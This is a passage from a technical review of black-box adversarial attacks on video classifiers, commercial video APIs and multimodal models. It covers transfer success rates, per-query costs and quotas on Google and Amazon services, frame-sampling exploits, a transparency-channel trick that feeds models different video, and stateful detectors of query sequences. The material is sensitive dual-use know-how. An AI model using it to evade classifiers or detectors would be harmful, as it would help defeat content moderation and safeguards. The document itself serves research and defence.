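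Lu and colleagues tested transfer with less knowledge of the target model, attacking video-language models, which answer questions about a clip in words. Using the image encoder SigLIP, they changed 76% of the correct answers to action-recognition questions from LLaVA-NeXT, which contains SigLIP. Against two commercial models of 2025, whose encoders are not public, they changed only 48.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 33.3% for GPT-5 mini, even after doubling the bound to 16 levels.

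Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs*, found a similar drop when transferring perturbations between open models. A perturbation computed on Video-LLaMA changed 64% of that model's correct answers but only 12 to 25% of the correct answers from three other models. I2V, which uses image models, averaged 36% across all four. Their own method, which uses an image-language model, reached 58%, but it requires the attacker to know the question and the correct answer in advance.

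### What the attacker exchanges for queries

Transfer attacks need only a modest amount of additional computation. I2V with four image models runs 7,680 forward and backward passes for a 32-frame clip, about as many as V-BAD's untargeted attack on I3D with UCF-101, which also needed thousands of queries. The Transferable Video Attack takes 9.8 seconds per clip on one data-centre graphics card, about as long as ten queries to a service that answers one per second. Universal perturbations, such as those that *Breaking Temporal Consistency* (2023) builds from image models and photographs, can be computed once and reused on any number of clips. Training the substitute model takes the most computation, but an attacker can avoid it by downloading a public model.

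Transfer attacks depend more on prior knowledge. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) states that a substitute's training data must closely resemble the target's, while label-only attacks need up to tens of thousands of very similar queries. The video results support a weaker claim about training data, since I2V uses no video data. But success falls as the substitute and target become less similar. In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, with a bound of 20% of the brightness range, a flicker made on R(2+1)D fooled R3D on 74.6% of clips, compared with 90.3% for one made on R3D itself. When Gupta and colleagues computed a flicker with the same bound on their UCF-101 substitute, it fooled the Kinetics-400 target on only 15.2% of clips.

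Small perturbations also transfer less reliably. With a bound of 5%, the flicker made on R(2+1)D fooled another classifier, MC3, on 18.4% of clips. Random flicker fooled it on 17.4%, and a flicker made on MC3 itself fooled it on 41.3%.

The evidence that targeted attacks transfer poorly comes mainly from images. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), one team's untargeted perturbations, limited to 16 levels, fooled most undefended networks about 90% of the time, but the team concluded that its targeted attack "does not transfer well". The reason plausibly applies to video too. An attack can cause some error by destroying features that two networks share, but to produce a chosen label it must move the features into a region whose boundaries differ between networks. No targeted results on video have been published for any of the four main attacks in this section, so nobody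 has measured how much less often they would succeed. V-BAD did achieve targeted success with image models, but it needed tens of thousands of queries.

An attacker who makes no queries also can't tell which clips have failed. I2V fails on about a third of clips on UCF-101 and a fifth on Kinetics-400. A single query per clip would reveal the failures, and the attacker could then run a query-based attack on those alone. If transfer works on 70% of clips and the rest need 5,000 queries each, the average is 1 + 0.3 × 5,000 = 1,501 queries, while the median is 1. The true average would probably be higher, because the clips that resist transfer may well resist other attacks too.

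## Deployed video analysis services

All the query counts for video attacks given in earlier sections come from classifiers that researchers ran themselves. No published study reports how many queries an attacker needs to estimate a gradient through a live commercial video service. The two most detailed tests of such a service, both from 2017, changed its labels without estimating a gradient. The closest evidence on gradient estimation comes from commercial services that label images.

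### Google's video service in 2017

Google's Cloud Video Intelligence API is a paid service that labels the contents of an uploaded video and gives each label a confidence score. In March 2017, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Cloud Video Intelligence API Built for Summarizing Videos*, tested it on three sample videos from its demonstration website. They inserted a still image into each video once every two seconds, which at 25 frames per second is one frame in 50. With four different images, that made 12 altered videos. The top label and its confidence score were:

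| Inserted image | "Animals" | "GoogleFiber" | "JaneGoodall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Audi (98%) | Audi (98%) | Audi (98%) |
| Building | Building (89%) | Classical architecture (95%) | Classical architecture (95%) |
| Plate of food | Pasta (99%) | Noodle (99%) | Pasta (99%) |
| Laptop | Laptop (91%) | Laptop (91%) | Laptop (91%) |

The remaining labels for each video also described only the inserted image. The service labels individual shots (continuous stretches from one camera) as well, and changing all of those labels required inserting one image per second.

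In a second study, *Attacking Automatic Video Analysis Algorithms* (April 2017), Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues explained why so few frames were enough. They found that the service returned identical labels and scores whenever they resubmitted a video. They then made a one-minute video in which every frame showed the same building, and replaced one frame in each second with a picture of a car. If the car was in the first frame of each second, every label described a car. In any other position, it had no effect on the labels. The service evidently based its labels on only one frame per second. At 25 frames per second, this comparison takes 26 submissions, one for the original video and one for each position.

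Weaker changes to the sampled frames also fooled the service. It still returned only labels for the car when the sampled frames were blends of one quarter car picture and three quarters original frame. Setting a random 5% of the pixel values in the sampled frames to the minimum or maximum produced unrelated labels, although this changed only about 0.2% of the pixel values in the whole video.

### Sparse sampling is a different weakness

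These attacks exploited how the service chose frames. A person shown only the frames sampled from the videos with inserted images would have given much the same labels as the service, so the results don't show that its classifier was sensitive to small perturbations. The changes were also large. Blending in another picture at 25% weight can change a pixel value by up to 64 brightness levels, compared with 13 for the usual bound of ε = 0.05.

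Hosseini and colleagues report the more relevant test only in a footnote. They also submitted videos made of adversarial examples, and the service resisted them. The footnote doesn't give the number of videos, the perturbation bound or how the perturbations were computed, so the result is weak evidence of robustness. The result also doesn't show whether an attacker who adjusted the perturbation after each answer would have succeeded.

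Brightening a single frame by 10 levels was enough to make Google's shot detector falsely report a new shot. To hide real shot changes, Hosseini and colleagues wrote their own detector, which compared the brightness histograms of neighbouring frames, and smoothed the frames around each change until their detector no longer found it. The smoothed versions of all three sample videos also fooled Google's detector. The attack therefore transferred to a live video service, but detecting a shot change is a much simpler task than recognising an action.

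They proposed sampling frames at random as a defence. They simulated it by inserting the image at two random positions per second while the service kept its fixed sampling. The service then returned mostly the original labels and none for the inserted image. Random sampling should also make gradient estimation harder. Two queries that differ only by faint noise would give scores for different frames, and the difference between the frames could easily outweigh the effect of the noise. The attacker would have to average over many more answers, but they didn't measure how many.

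Google Cloud's *Analyze videos for labels* still describes sparse sampling, in which frame-level analysis uses one frame per second, but doesn't specify which frame. Google ended support for the Video Intelligence API on 14 September 2026, according to the Chinese notice *弃用 Video Intelligence API*, and will shut it down a year later. Google Cloud's *Video Intelligence API Deprecations* recommends moving to Google's Gemini models.

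### Tests on commercial video models in 2025 and 2026

Recent tests have moved to multimodal models, which accept images or video along with text. The attacks in these tests use few or no queries to the target to find a perturbation. *CAVALRY-V* (2025) generates perturbations with a trained network and tests them on models including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0. The Transferable Video Attack, tested on GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, also computed its perturbations in advance.

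*Can You Trust What You See?* (2025) resembles the 2017 studies in that its attack exploits how the system prepares the video. The attack uses the video's transparency channel so that viewers see one video while the model receives another. It needs no queries, and the paper demonstrates it on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

*DUO* (Yao, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) presents a query-based attack designed for cloud services that return a list of similar videos. It shows how an attacker might use a ranked list in place of scores or labels. The experiments used four laboratory models and clips from UCF-101 and HMDB-51. They didn't include a live service, so they don't establish how a commercial retrieval service would respond.

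### Query-based attacks on image services

The nearest precedent for gradient estimation against a live video service is the first targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision, which Ilyas and colleagues carried out in 2018. Cloud Vision returned at most ten labels per image, from an unpublished list of several thousand, and its scores had no clear interpretation as probabilities. The attack used NES with the method the group had developed for incomplete scores.

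An earlier version of their paper, *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples (superceded)* (2017), illustrates the attack with an image to which the service assigned the chosen wrong label. The perturbation bound was 0.1, twice the bound in their main laboratory tests. The example shows gradient estimation can work through a commercial interface, but one image can't establish a success rate or a typical number of queries.

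Some later attacks on image services needed far fewer queries. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* reports a label-only attack that took about 10 to 20 queries on services from Google, Tencent, Baidu and Imagga. Because commercial queries are expensive, the experiment compared it with only one older method, which took tens or hundreds.

*DP-TRAE* (2025) reports a 92% success rate on 50 images submitted to Baidu's service, where success meant misleading the service about all of its top three categories. The attack begins with a perturbation computed on a substitute model, and many images fooled the service before the attack had used all its queries. The success rate therefore reflects transfer from the substitute model as well as search through queries.

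Wu et al. (2025), however, attacked cloud image services directly in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* and found the attacks less effective than research papers suggest. Recent papers had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, which Wu et al. attribute partly to common mistakes in evaluation.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) tested AttackVLM, a query-based attack, on three multimodal models: GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With up to 241 queries per image, the attack succeeded on no more than 2% of images.

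These success rates are hard to compare because the studies used different targets and definitions of success. If an attack only has to change the top label, a change from "sedan" to "car" might count as a success on a service with thousands of overlapping labels. DP-TRAE's criterion would exclude that result if "sedan" stayed in the top three. The low query counts on image services show that some commercial systems are vulnerable to attacks that use few queries, but they don't show how many queries an attack on a video service would need.

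### Differences from a laboratory target

In most laboratory attacks, the attacker submits an array of numbers and immediately receives an answer about exactly those numbers. Commercial video services differ in several ways:

| | Typical laboratory classifier | Google and Amazon video services |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Exact pixel values | A complete video file |
| Frames analysed | Known to the researcher | Chosen by the service |
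| Answer | One label, often with scores | Labels for the video and for parts of it |
| Low-confidence labels | Available if the attack uses all scores | Often missing |
| Timing | Immediate | Delayed |
| Rate | Depends on the researcher's hardware | Depends on the account's quotas |

Amazon's equivalent service, Rekognition Video, accepts only video compressed in the H.264 format, according to AWS's *Working with stored video analysis operations*. Rounding to 8 bits would erase much of V-BAD's faint test noise, and compression could remove more.

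Compression also affects the final perturbation. Hosseini and colleagues explain that when noise differs from frame to frame, the encoder must lower the quality of individual frames to keep the same compression ratio. Noise repeated across frames should compress better, so the attack that needs the fewest queries on uncompressed arrays may not need the fewest on compressed video files.

In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) treat surviving compression, evading automatic detectors and escaping human notice as separate requirements. They found that leading image attacks tended to do well on one of the three at the expense of the others. A success rate measured without compression is therefore weak evidence of whether the same perturbation would work in an uploaded file.

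As with TSN, an attacker who doesn't know which frames the service samples wastes part of the perturbation on ignored frames but, to first order, doesn't need more queries. If the service samples unpredictably, though, its answers also become noisy.

The scores are harder to use than laboratory probabilities. In the 2017 test with the "JaneGoodall" video and the laptop image, the service returned "Laptop" at 91% and "Personal computer" at 83%. These add up to more than 100%, so lowering one score doesn't necessarily raise another. By default, the service also leaves out video-level and shot-level labels with a confidence below 0.3 and frame-level labels below 0.4, according to Google Cloud's *Method* reference page. Users can lower these thresholds, but not below 0.1. Until a label reaches the threshold, the attacker can't tell whether its score is rising.

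A service may return different labels for different parts of a video, so an attack can succeed on one part and fail on another. The model can also change during a long attack. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* describe frequent updates to its label detection models, which could make earlier gradient estimates outdated.

### The price of 1,000 to 100,000 queries

Google and Amazon both charge $0.10 per minute of video for label detection. Google gives each customer 1,000 free minutes a month. Google Cloud's *Video Intelligence API pricing* is ambiguous about short clips. Its rule is that partial minutes round up to the next full minute, but its worked example adds up the seconds of 1,000 requests before calculating the price. If the rule applies to each request, a ten-second clip costs as much as a full minute.

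AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing* lists no minimum fee, and the company bills for the minutes it successfully processes. Its price and billing pages don't mention a minimum duration per clip. For a ten-second clip, the cost within a single month would be:

| Queries | Google, seconds added together | Google, each clip rounded up | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $0 | $0 | $17 |
| 10,000 | $67 | $900 | $167 |
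| 100,000 | $1,567 | $9,900 | $1,667 |

The Google figures include the free minutes, and the Amazon figures leave out introductory offers. Neither includes storage. Other services may be cheaper. Alibaba Cloud's billing example for automated video review uses a rate of $0.0266 per minute, which falls to $0.024 after 3,000 minutes. At the higher rate, 10,000 ten-second clips would cost about $44.

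Video remains much more expensive to query than still images. Amazon charges $0.001 to label an image and about 17 times as much for a ten-second clip. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* estimates that 121 image queries to multimodal models cost $0.15 to $0.21, or less than $0.002 each.

At these prices, cost alone would not stop a determined attacker who needed 10,000 queries for one important clip. Cost would matter more to someone who wanted to alter thousands of clips, or to a researcher testing several methods on 100 clips each. At Amazon's price, each attack that failed after reaching V-BAD's cap of 300,000 queries would cost $5,000.

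These prices also come from services that sell labels to customers. A social media platform may charge nothing for uploads, but it can warn or ban a user whose clip its filter rejects. On such a platform, a rejected query hurts the attacker much more than an accepted one, so the total number of queries is a poor measure of how hard the attack is to carry out.

### Quotas and delayed answers

Google's default quotas allow 60 requests and about three minutes of processed video per minute, according to Google Cloud. For ten-second clips, the second limit is stricter and allows only 18 queries a minute. Amazon allows five new jobs per second and 20 jobs at once, according to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition endpoints and quotas*. The number of queries this allows depends on how long each job takes, and the table uses an illustrative 20 seconds.

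| Queries | Google, default quota | Amazon, 20 seconds per job |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 56 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 10,000 | 9.3 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 100,000 | 3.9 days | 28 hours |

Customers of both companies can ask for higher quotas. These times are minimums because they assume the attacker always has enough clips ready to submit. An attack often has to wait for one answer before it can compute the next query.

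The delay therefore affects some methods more than others, and on a slow service a method that needs fewer queries can still take longer. V-BAD submits 48 independent queries for each gradient estimate. With 20 jobs running at once and 20 seconds per job, those queries take a minute, and 10,000 of them take about 3.5 hours. The Motion-Excited Sampler submits two queries, updates the clip and then submits a third. Each round takes 40 seconds, so 10,000 queries take about 37 hours.

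### Detecting a sequence of similar queries

In stateful detection, a service keeps a record of earlier queries and compares each new one with them to look for long runs of similar queries. This can reveal the search for an adversarial example even if the service can't recognise the example itself.

But harmless inputs can also be very similar, such as successive images from a fixed camera. In June 2026, Lee, Fang and Chang addressed this with a two-stage detector in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*. The first stage compares small parts of each image with parts of earlier images and groups similar queries into a sequence. Once a sequence contains at least 15 queries, the second stage examines how the model's score for the first predicted label changes over the sequence.

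In an attack, each query depends on previous answers, so the scores tend to show a trend. The operator can test for correlation between scores at different points in the sequence. Scores for similar but unrelated images should be less correlated. This test works even if customers see only labels, because the operator still has the scores.

Lee and colleagues tested the detector on two image classifiers, one for CIFAR-10's small images and one for ImageNet photographs. They used five attacks, including Boundary Attack and HopSkipJumpAttack, and mixed the first 50 queries of each attack with 5,000 ordinary images and 2,000 camera stills. On average, the detector identified an attack within 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is close to the experiment's maximum of 50.

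The table compares the detector with Blacklight, an earlier detector that relies only on similarity. The default version of Blacklight uses its recommended settings, and the tuned version uses settings that Lee and colleagues chose to maximise its accuracy.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, true positives | CIFAR-10, false positives | ImageNet, true positives | ImageNet, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
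| Blacklight, default | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Two-stage detector | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

With default settings, most of Blacklight's false positives were camera stills. The two-stage detector's false positives on ImageNet came from images with overlapping backgrounds. In a separate test on whole sequences, the two-stage detector flagged no harmless sequences, including those of successive camera stills, while Blacklight flagged every sequence of highly similar images.

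The 6% false positive rate is hard to interpret because the paper defines the term in two ways. Under the usual definition, the detector flagged about 420 of the 7,000 harmless images. Under the other, 6% of the flagged queries were harmless, which could be only a few images. The difference matters for a large service, because a detector that flagged 6% of harmless queries would raise 60,000 false alarms a day if the service received a million such queries.

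### What remains untested for video

If detection worked as quickly on video, it would catch V-BAD around its first gradient estimate. It would do little against a perturbation computed elsewhere and submitted once, because a single query gives it no sequence to detect. The detector was tested only on image classifiers, and the camera stills were separate images rather than clips.

Harmless video may be harder to distinguish from an attack. Users upload the same clip at different resolutions, publish several edits of it, or divide a long recording into similar parts. Scores can also show a trend, for example as a person slowly walks into view of a fixed camera. The image test included successive stills, which cover part of this problem but don't show how a video classifier's scores change over overlapping clips.

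Storage and computation may also be a problem, because a ten-second clip at 25 frames per second contains 250 images and the service would have to decide which parts to keep and compare. Compression changes pixel values throughout a clip, so two copies of the same video may not match exactly. A useful test would measure how many queries a video attack makes before it is detected, and how often the detector flags ordinary re-uploads and neighbouring segments from the same camera.

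## Why published query counts disagree

Published averages for an untargeted attack on UCF-101 clips run from 22 queries to more than 70,000. Better methods account for part of that range. The rest comes from differences in how far the attacker may change a clip, when the researchers give up on it, whether failed attacks count towards the average, and which network is the target.

The table gives these conditions for the main methods. Attacks are untargeted and use UCF-101 unless otherwise noted, and a dash marks an unclear detail.

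| Attack | Target | Limit on the change | Cap | Answer used | Success rate | Queries | Clips in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-BAD (2019) | I3D | ε = 0.05 | 300,000 | Top label and probability | 100% | 3,642 | Successes |
| Heuristic attack (2019), rerun in 2021 | C3D | None | 60,000 | Top label and probability | 70.2% | 5,206 | All, failures at queries used |
| Motion-Excited Sampler (2020) | I3D | ε = 0.03 | 60,000 | Logits | 98.0% | 4,748 | All, failures at the cap |
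| Geo-TRAP (2021) | I3D | ε = 0.039 | 60,000 | Two highest probabilities | 97.4% | 4,887 | All |
| Image-to-Video (2021) | Six networks | ε = 0.063 | No queries | None | 65.7% | 0 | All |
| STDE (2023) | C3D | None | 10,000 | Label | 100% | 2,600 | All |
| Stylised logo (2024) | C3D | Visible logo | 300,000 | Scores | 96% | 3,314 | Successes |
| QEBB (2024) | C3D | — | — | Label | 100% | 352 | All |
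| TenAd (2025) | C3D | None | — | Label | 98.1% | 22.5 | — |
| DBA (2026), targeted | TSN, with UCF-101 and HMDB-51 | Mean squared error | 30,000 | Label | — | 9,870 | Clips that V-BAD and STDE also fooled |

Hardly any two rows share all their conditions, so the order of the query counts is not a ranking of the methods.

### Counting the failures

Suppose that an attack fools 70 of 100 clips after 5,000 queries each and fails on the other 30. The same attack then has at least four defensible averages:

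| Counting rule | Queries |
|---|---|
| Average over the successes | 5,000 |
| Average over all clips, cap of 60,000 | 21,500 |
| Average over all clips, cap of 30,000 | 12,500 |
| All queries divided by the number of successes, cap of 60,000 | 30,714 |

Jiang and colleagues average query counts over successful attacks only, which favours attacks that fail on the hard clips. Zhang and colleagues count each failure as having used the full query cap, so their averages depend heavily on the cap they chose. This rule suits an attacker who needs many adversarial clips and doesn't care which ones. The median over all clips here is 5,000 queries with either cap, and the cap doesn't affect it as long as more than half of the attacks succeed.

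Including failed attacks in the average can decide whether one method beats another. In Zhang and colleagues' attacks on I3D with UCF-101, NES averaged 23,531 queries and succeeded on 69.2% of clips. That average counts each failure as 60,000 queries, so failures contribute 0.308 × 60,000, or about 18,500. The remaining 5,000 or so works out to about 7,300 queries per successful clip. The same arithmetic turns V-BAD's 8,819 into about 7,250. V-BAD therefore uses 63% fewer queries than NES when failures are included, and about the same number when they are excluded.

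Li and colleagues also average over all clips. They do not report the figures in the last two columns below, which are calculated from their published table on the assumption that every failed attack used the full 60,000 queries.

| Classifier, UCF-101 | All clips, Motion-Excited Sampler | All clips, Geo-TRAP | Successes, Motion-Excited Sampler | Successes, Geo-TRAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D | 14,336 | 11,490 | about 4,000 | about 3,700 |
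| SlowFast | 4,673 | 1,547 | about 3,100 | about 840 |
| TPN | 20,369 | 17,716 | about 7,700 | about 4,400 |
| I3D | 7,400 | 4,887 | about 4,300 | about 3,400 |

On C3D, Geo-TRAP's advantage shrinks from 20% to 8% when failed clips are left out of the average. About nine tenths of the gap between the overall averages of 14,336 and 11,490 queries comes from Geo-TRAP's higher success rate (86.2% against 81.6%), a difference of about five clips out of 101. On TPN, leaving out failed clips increases the advantage from 13% to 43%, because both attacks fail on about a quarter of the clips and these failures make up most of each overall average.

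The heuristic attack's average of 5,206 queries in the same experiments can't follow this rule. The attack failed on 29.8% of the C3D clips, and at 60,000 queries each, those failures alone would bring the average to 17,880. In the paper's supplement, Li and colleagues report that the attack's gradient estimate fell to zero after some number of iterations. The attack then stopped making queries, so failed attempts ended before reaching 60,000.

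An attacker who can move on to another clip benefits when failed attempts use few queries. By the last rule in the first table, the heuristic attack used about 7,400 queries per adversarial clip, and Geo-TRAP used about 13,300. But Li and colleagues set no perturbation bound for the heuristic attack, reasoning that it changes only part of the clip. In their test on C3D with Jester, the most distorted frame of each clip had an average signal-to-noise ratio of 22.1 decibels, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 20 brightness levels. The change was about 10 levels for Geo-TRAP.

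*Generating Hard-Label Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Video Recognition Models* avoids part of the problem by averaging query counts over the clips that all the compared attacks fooled. This is fair to each attack, but it keeps only the easier clips. Adding a weak attack would also change the figures for the others.

### The same attack in different papers

V-BAD has been used as a baseline often enough to show how much the experimental setup alone can change a query count. Zhang and colleagues reran it on I3D with the perturbation bound ε reduced from 0.05 to 0.03. The number of queries should grow as 1/ε², so this reduction should multiply the count by (0.05/0.03)², or about 2.8.

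| Dataset | Jiang and colleagues, ε = 0.05 | Zhang and colleagues, ε = 0.03 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | 3,642 | 8,819 | 2.4 |
| HMDB-51 | 1,152 | 5,064 | 4.4 |
| Kinetics-400 | 1,012 | 4,047 | 4.0 |

The UCF-101 ratio is close to the prediction, and the true ratio may be closer still, because Zhang and colleagues counted three failed attacks as 60,000 queries each when those clips would have needed more. The ratios for HMDB-51 and Kinetics-400 fit less well. Almost every attack on those datasets succeeded in both papers, so counting rules can't explain the worse fit, but differences between the I3D networks may. Zhang and colleagues' network was about five percentage points more accurate on HMDB-51 and Kinetics-400 but only two points more accurate on UCF-101. The match on UCF-101 is weak support for the 1/ε² rule, because a change of network could have produced or hidden it.

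Across all the papers, V-BAD's average for untargeted attacks on UCF-101 ranges from 784 queries, on CNN+LSTM, to the 71,481 that *TenAd* reports on C3D, a 91-fold difference for what is nominally the same attack. Later papers can also misreport the settings of the original experiment. Jing and colleagues' 2026 paper on DBA gives V-BAD's original query cap correctly as 300,000 in one passage but as 600,000 in another.

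The Motion-Excited Sampler also needed more queries when another group ran it. In the original paper, it took 6,101 queries with optical flow on I3D with UCF-101. Li and colleagues allowed a larger perturbation, which should have reduced the count to about 3,600, but they measured 7,400. Their untargeted loss uses probabilities instead of logits, a switch that nearly doubled the count in Zhang and colleagues' own test. If Li and colleagues used the probability loss for this baseline too, it could explain nearly all of the difference. Their I3D was also much less accurate, at 71.7% against 93.6%.

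Different kinds of limits can't be converted into one another. If every value in a clip changes by about 13 levels, the most that ε = 0.05 allows, the mean squared error is about 163. That clip would count as a success for Jiang and colleagues but as a failure under the threshold of 25 that Jing and colleagues use in their main tests of success rates.

### Testing the effect of ε

The Geo-TRAP supplement is better evidence on the effect of ε, because Li and colleagues changed only that bound. On Jester, where nearly every attack succeeds, doubling the bound from 8 to 16 levels cut the query count by a factor of at least four on three of the four classifiers. The effect looks much weaker on UCF-101, but only when the average includes failed attacks. The last column again assumes that each failed attack used 60,000 queries.

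| Geo-TRAP, untargeted, UCF-101 | 8 levels | 16 levels | Reduction, all clips | Reduction, successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D | 12,100 | 9,006 | 1.3 times | 3.5 times |
| SlowFast | 2,064 | 858 | 2.4 times | 3.4 times |
| TPN | 18,433 | 15,972 | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| I3D | 6,647 | 2,643 | 2.5 times | 3.4 times |

The recalculated factors are rough, especially for SlowFast, where one more or one fewer failed clip would change the result considerably. Still, three of the four factors are close to the predicted value of 4.

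Doubling the bound from 8 to 16 levels turned only one or two clips per classifier from failures into successes. If the clips had failed only because they needed more queries than the cap allowed, more of them should have succeeded at the larger bound. A clip that needed 100,000 queries at 8 levels, for example, should need 25,000 at 16, well under the cap. The failures probably have another cause, plausibly saturated probabilities, which leave almost no slope to measure.

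The 1/ε² rule also has clear exceptions. The Motion-Excited Sampler's untargeted attacks on SlowFast with Jester all succeeded at both bounds, but the average query count fell only from 1,926 to 1,421. Geo-TRAP's targeted attacks on C3D with Jester also all succeeded, and their query count fell by a factor of 2.2. The rule is accurate enough to show that counts measured at different bounds aren't comparable, but not to convert one into the other.

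### Does accuracy make a classifier harder to attack?

Two studies reach apparently opposite conclusions about how a target classifier's accuracy affects its robustness. Jiang and colleagues found that CNN+LSTM, the less accurate of their two networks, resisted targeted attacks better, and they attribute this to its lower accuracy. Zhang and colleagues conclude from untargeted attacks that a more accurate classifier is likely to be more robust.

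Both could be right. A less accurate classifier may give the correct label a smaller lead, which helps an untargeted attack. But in a targeted attack, it may recognise the target class only weakly and drop that label early.

The evidence for either claim is weak. CNN+LSTM and I3D differ in design as well as accuracy. The patent on V-BAD gives one comparison within a single design, in which a slightly less accurate I3D took about a fifth more queries for targeted attacks. That agrees with Jiang and colleagues, but two experiments can differ by that much for other reasons. Zhang and colleagues' own data include a counterexample, in which V-BAD's targeted attacks on Something-Something V2 needed fewer queries on TSN2D than on I3D, although TSN2D was far less accurate (35% against 50%).

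Their untargeted results are no clearer, because which network looks more robust depends on the attack. I3D was more accurate than TSN2D on all four datasets, so they would expect attacks on it to need more queries. The Motion-Excited Sampler with motion vectors did need more queries on I3D for three of the datasets, but NES needed more on TSN2D for three of them.

Li and colleagues' four classifiers provide a broader test because they were all trained with the same toolbox at its default settings. On UCF-101, SlowFast was the most accurate, at 85.4%, yet Geo-TRAP's untargeted attack needed only 1,547 queries against it, compared with 17,716 against TPN, which was 11 points less accurate. On Jester, all four were between 89.5% and 91.2% accurate, but the counts ranged from 521 to 3,315. Differences in design evidently matter more than accuracy here, so a query count for one network is a poor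 guide to the count for another that is equally accurate.

### Adversarially trained models and transformers

Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, is the standard way to make a classifier harder to fool. *FrameShield* (Nafez, Vasei and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a detector of unusual events in surveillance video and tested the result with NES and the bandit attack. The detector gives each 16-frame chunk an anomaly score. The table shows the AUROC, which is the probability (in per cent) that a random abnormal frame scores higher than a random normal one, so guessing would give 50.

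| Attack | TAD (traffic) | UCF-Crime | MSAD (mixed scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 80.2 | 78.9 |
| NES | 84.2 | 79.8 | 78.4 |
| Bandit | 83.5 | 79.3 | 77.9 |
| White-box, 1,000 steps | 77.2 | 78.7 | 76.2 |

The query attacks lowered the AUROC by at most 1.6 points, but Nafez and colleagues don't report how many queries the attacks used. They trained the detector and ran their standard tests with a bound of half a brightness level out of 255, about a twenty-fifth of ε = 0.05. By the 1/ε² rule, an attack that took 1,000 queries at ε = 0.05 would take about 650,000 at half a level, even on a network with no defence. The weak effect of NES could therefore come from the small bound instead of the training.

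A query attack on the undefended detector would distinguish between the two explanations, but Nafez and colleagues tested that detector only with white-box attacks, which reduced its AUROC on TAD from 90.3 to 3.4. It is also unclear whether the training would work at the bounds in the main table. On another dataset, ShanghaiTech, raising the training bound from half a level to one level cut the AUROC on unaltered video from 95.4 to 68.1.

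There are no comparable query counts for video transformers. None of the targets in the main table is a transformer. FrameShield's detector uses X-CLIP, a transformer-based model of video and text, but its results come without a query budget, so they aren't comparable. Gupta and colleagues attacked two transformers, but their attack didn't estimate a gradient through the target, so its results aren't comparable either.

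Research on image attacks now covers newer models, but the counting problem remains. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) tests query-based attacks on convolutional networks, transformers, state-space models (which process an image as a sequence) and adversarially trained networks, but averages queries over successful attacks only. The attack it introduces had the highest success rate on all eight targets and the lowest query count on seven. It was not necessarily less efficient on the eighth, because it may have succeeded on harder images where the other attacks failed, and their averages exclude those images.

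### What a comparable report would contain

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that no single measure balances the number of queries against the success rate. Plotting the share of clips fooled after each number of queries, at a fixed ε, avoids the need for one. Readers can take the median from the curve, or the success rate at any lower query cap. Jiang and colleagues drew such curves for their targeted attacks in 2019, and Jing and colleagues drew them in 2026.

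To make two curves comparable, a report would also need:

- the perturbation bound, checked after rounding the clip to 8 bits, and results for at least one other bound
- the exact answer that the attack reads, including whether it uses logits or probabilities
- the number of queries for every clip, including those that failed attacks used before stopping
- any queries made beforehand, such as those for training an agent or finding a starting clip
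- the target's weights, accuracy, clip length and frame size
- the list of clips and, for targeted attacks, the chosen labels and starting clips
- several runs with different random seeds

Repeated runs matter because query counts vary widely between runs. Across Li and colleagues' five runs of Geo-TRAP, the standard deviation was about a quarter of the average. Publishing the counts for individual clips would let other researchers compare two attacks on the same clips and apply whichever counting rule they prefer. This would take little extra work, since researchers already need these counts to calculate an average.
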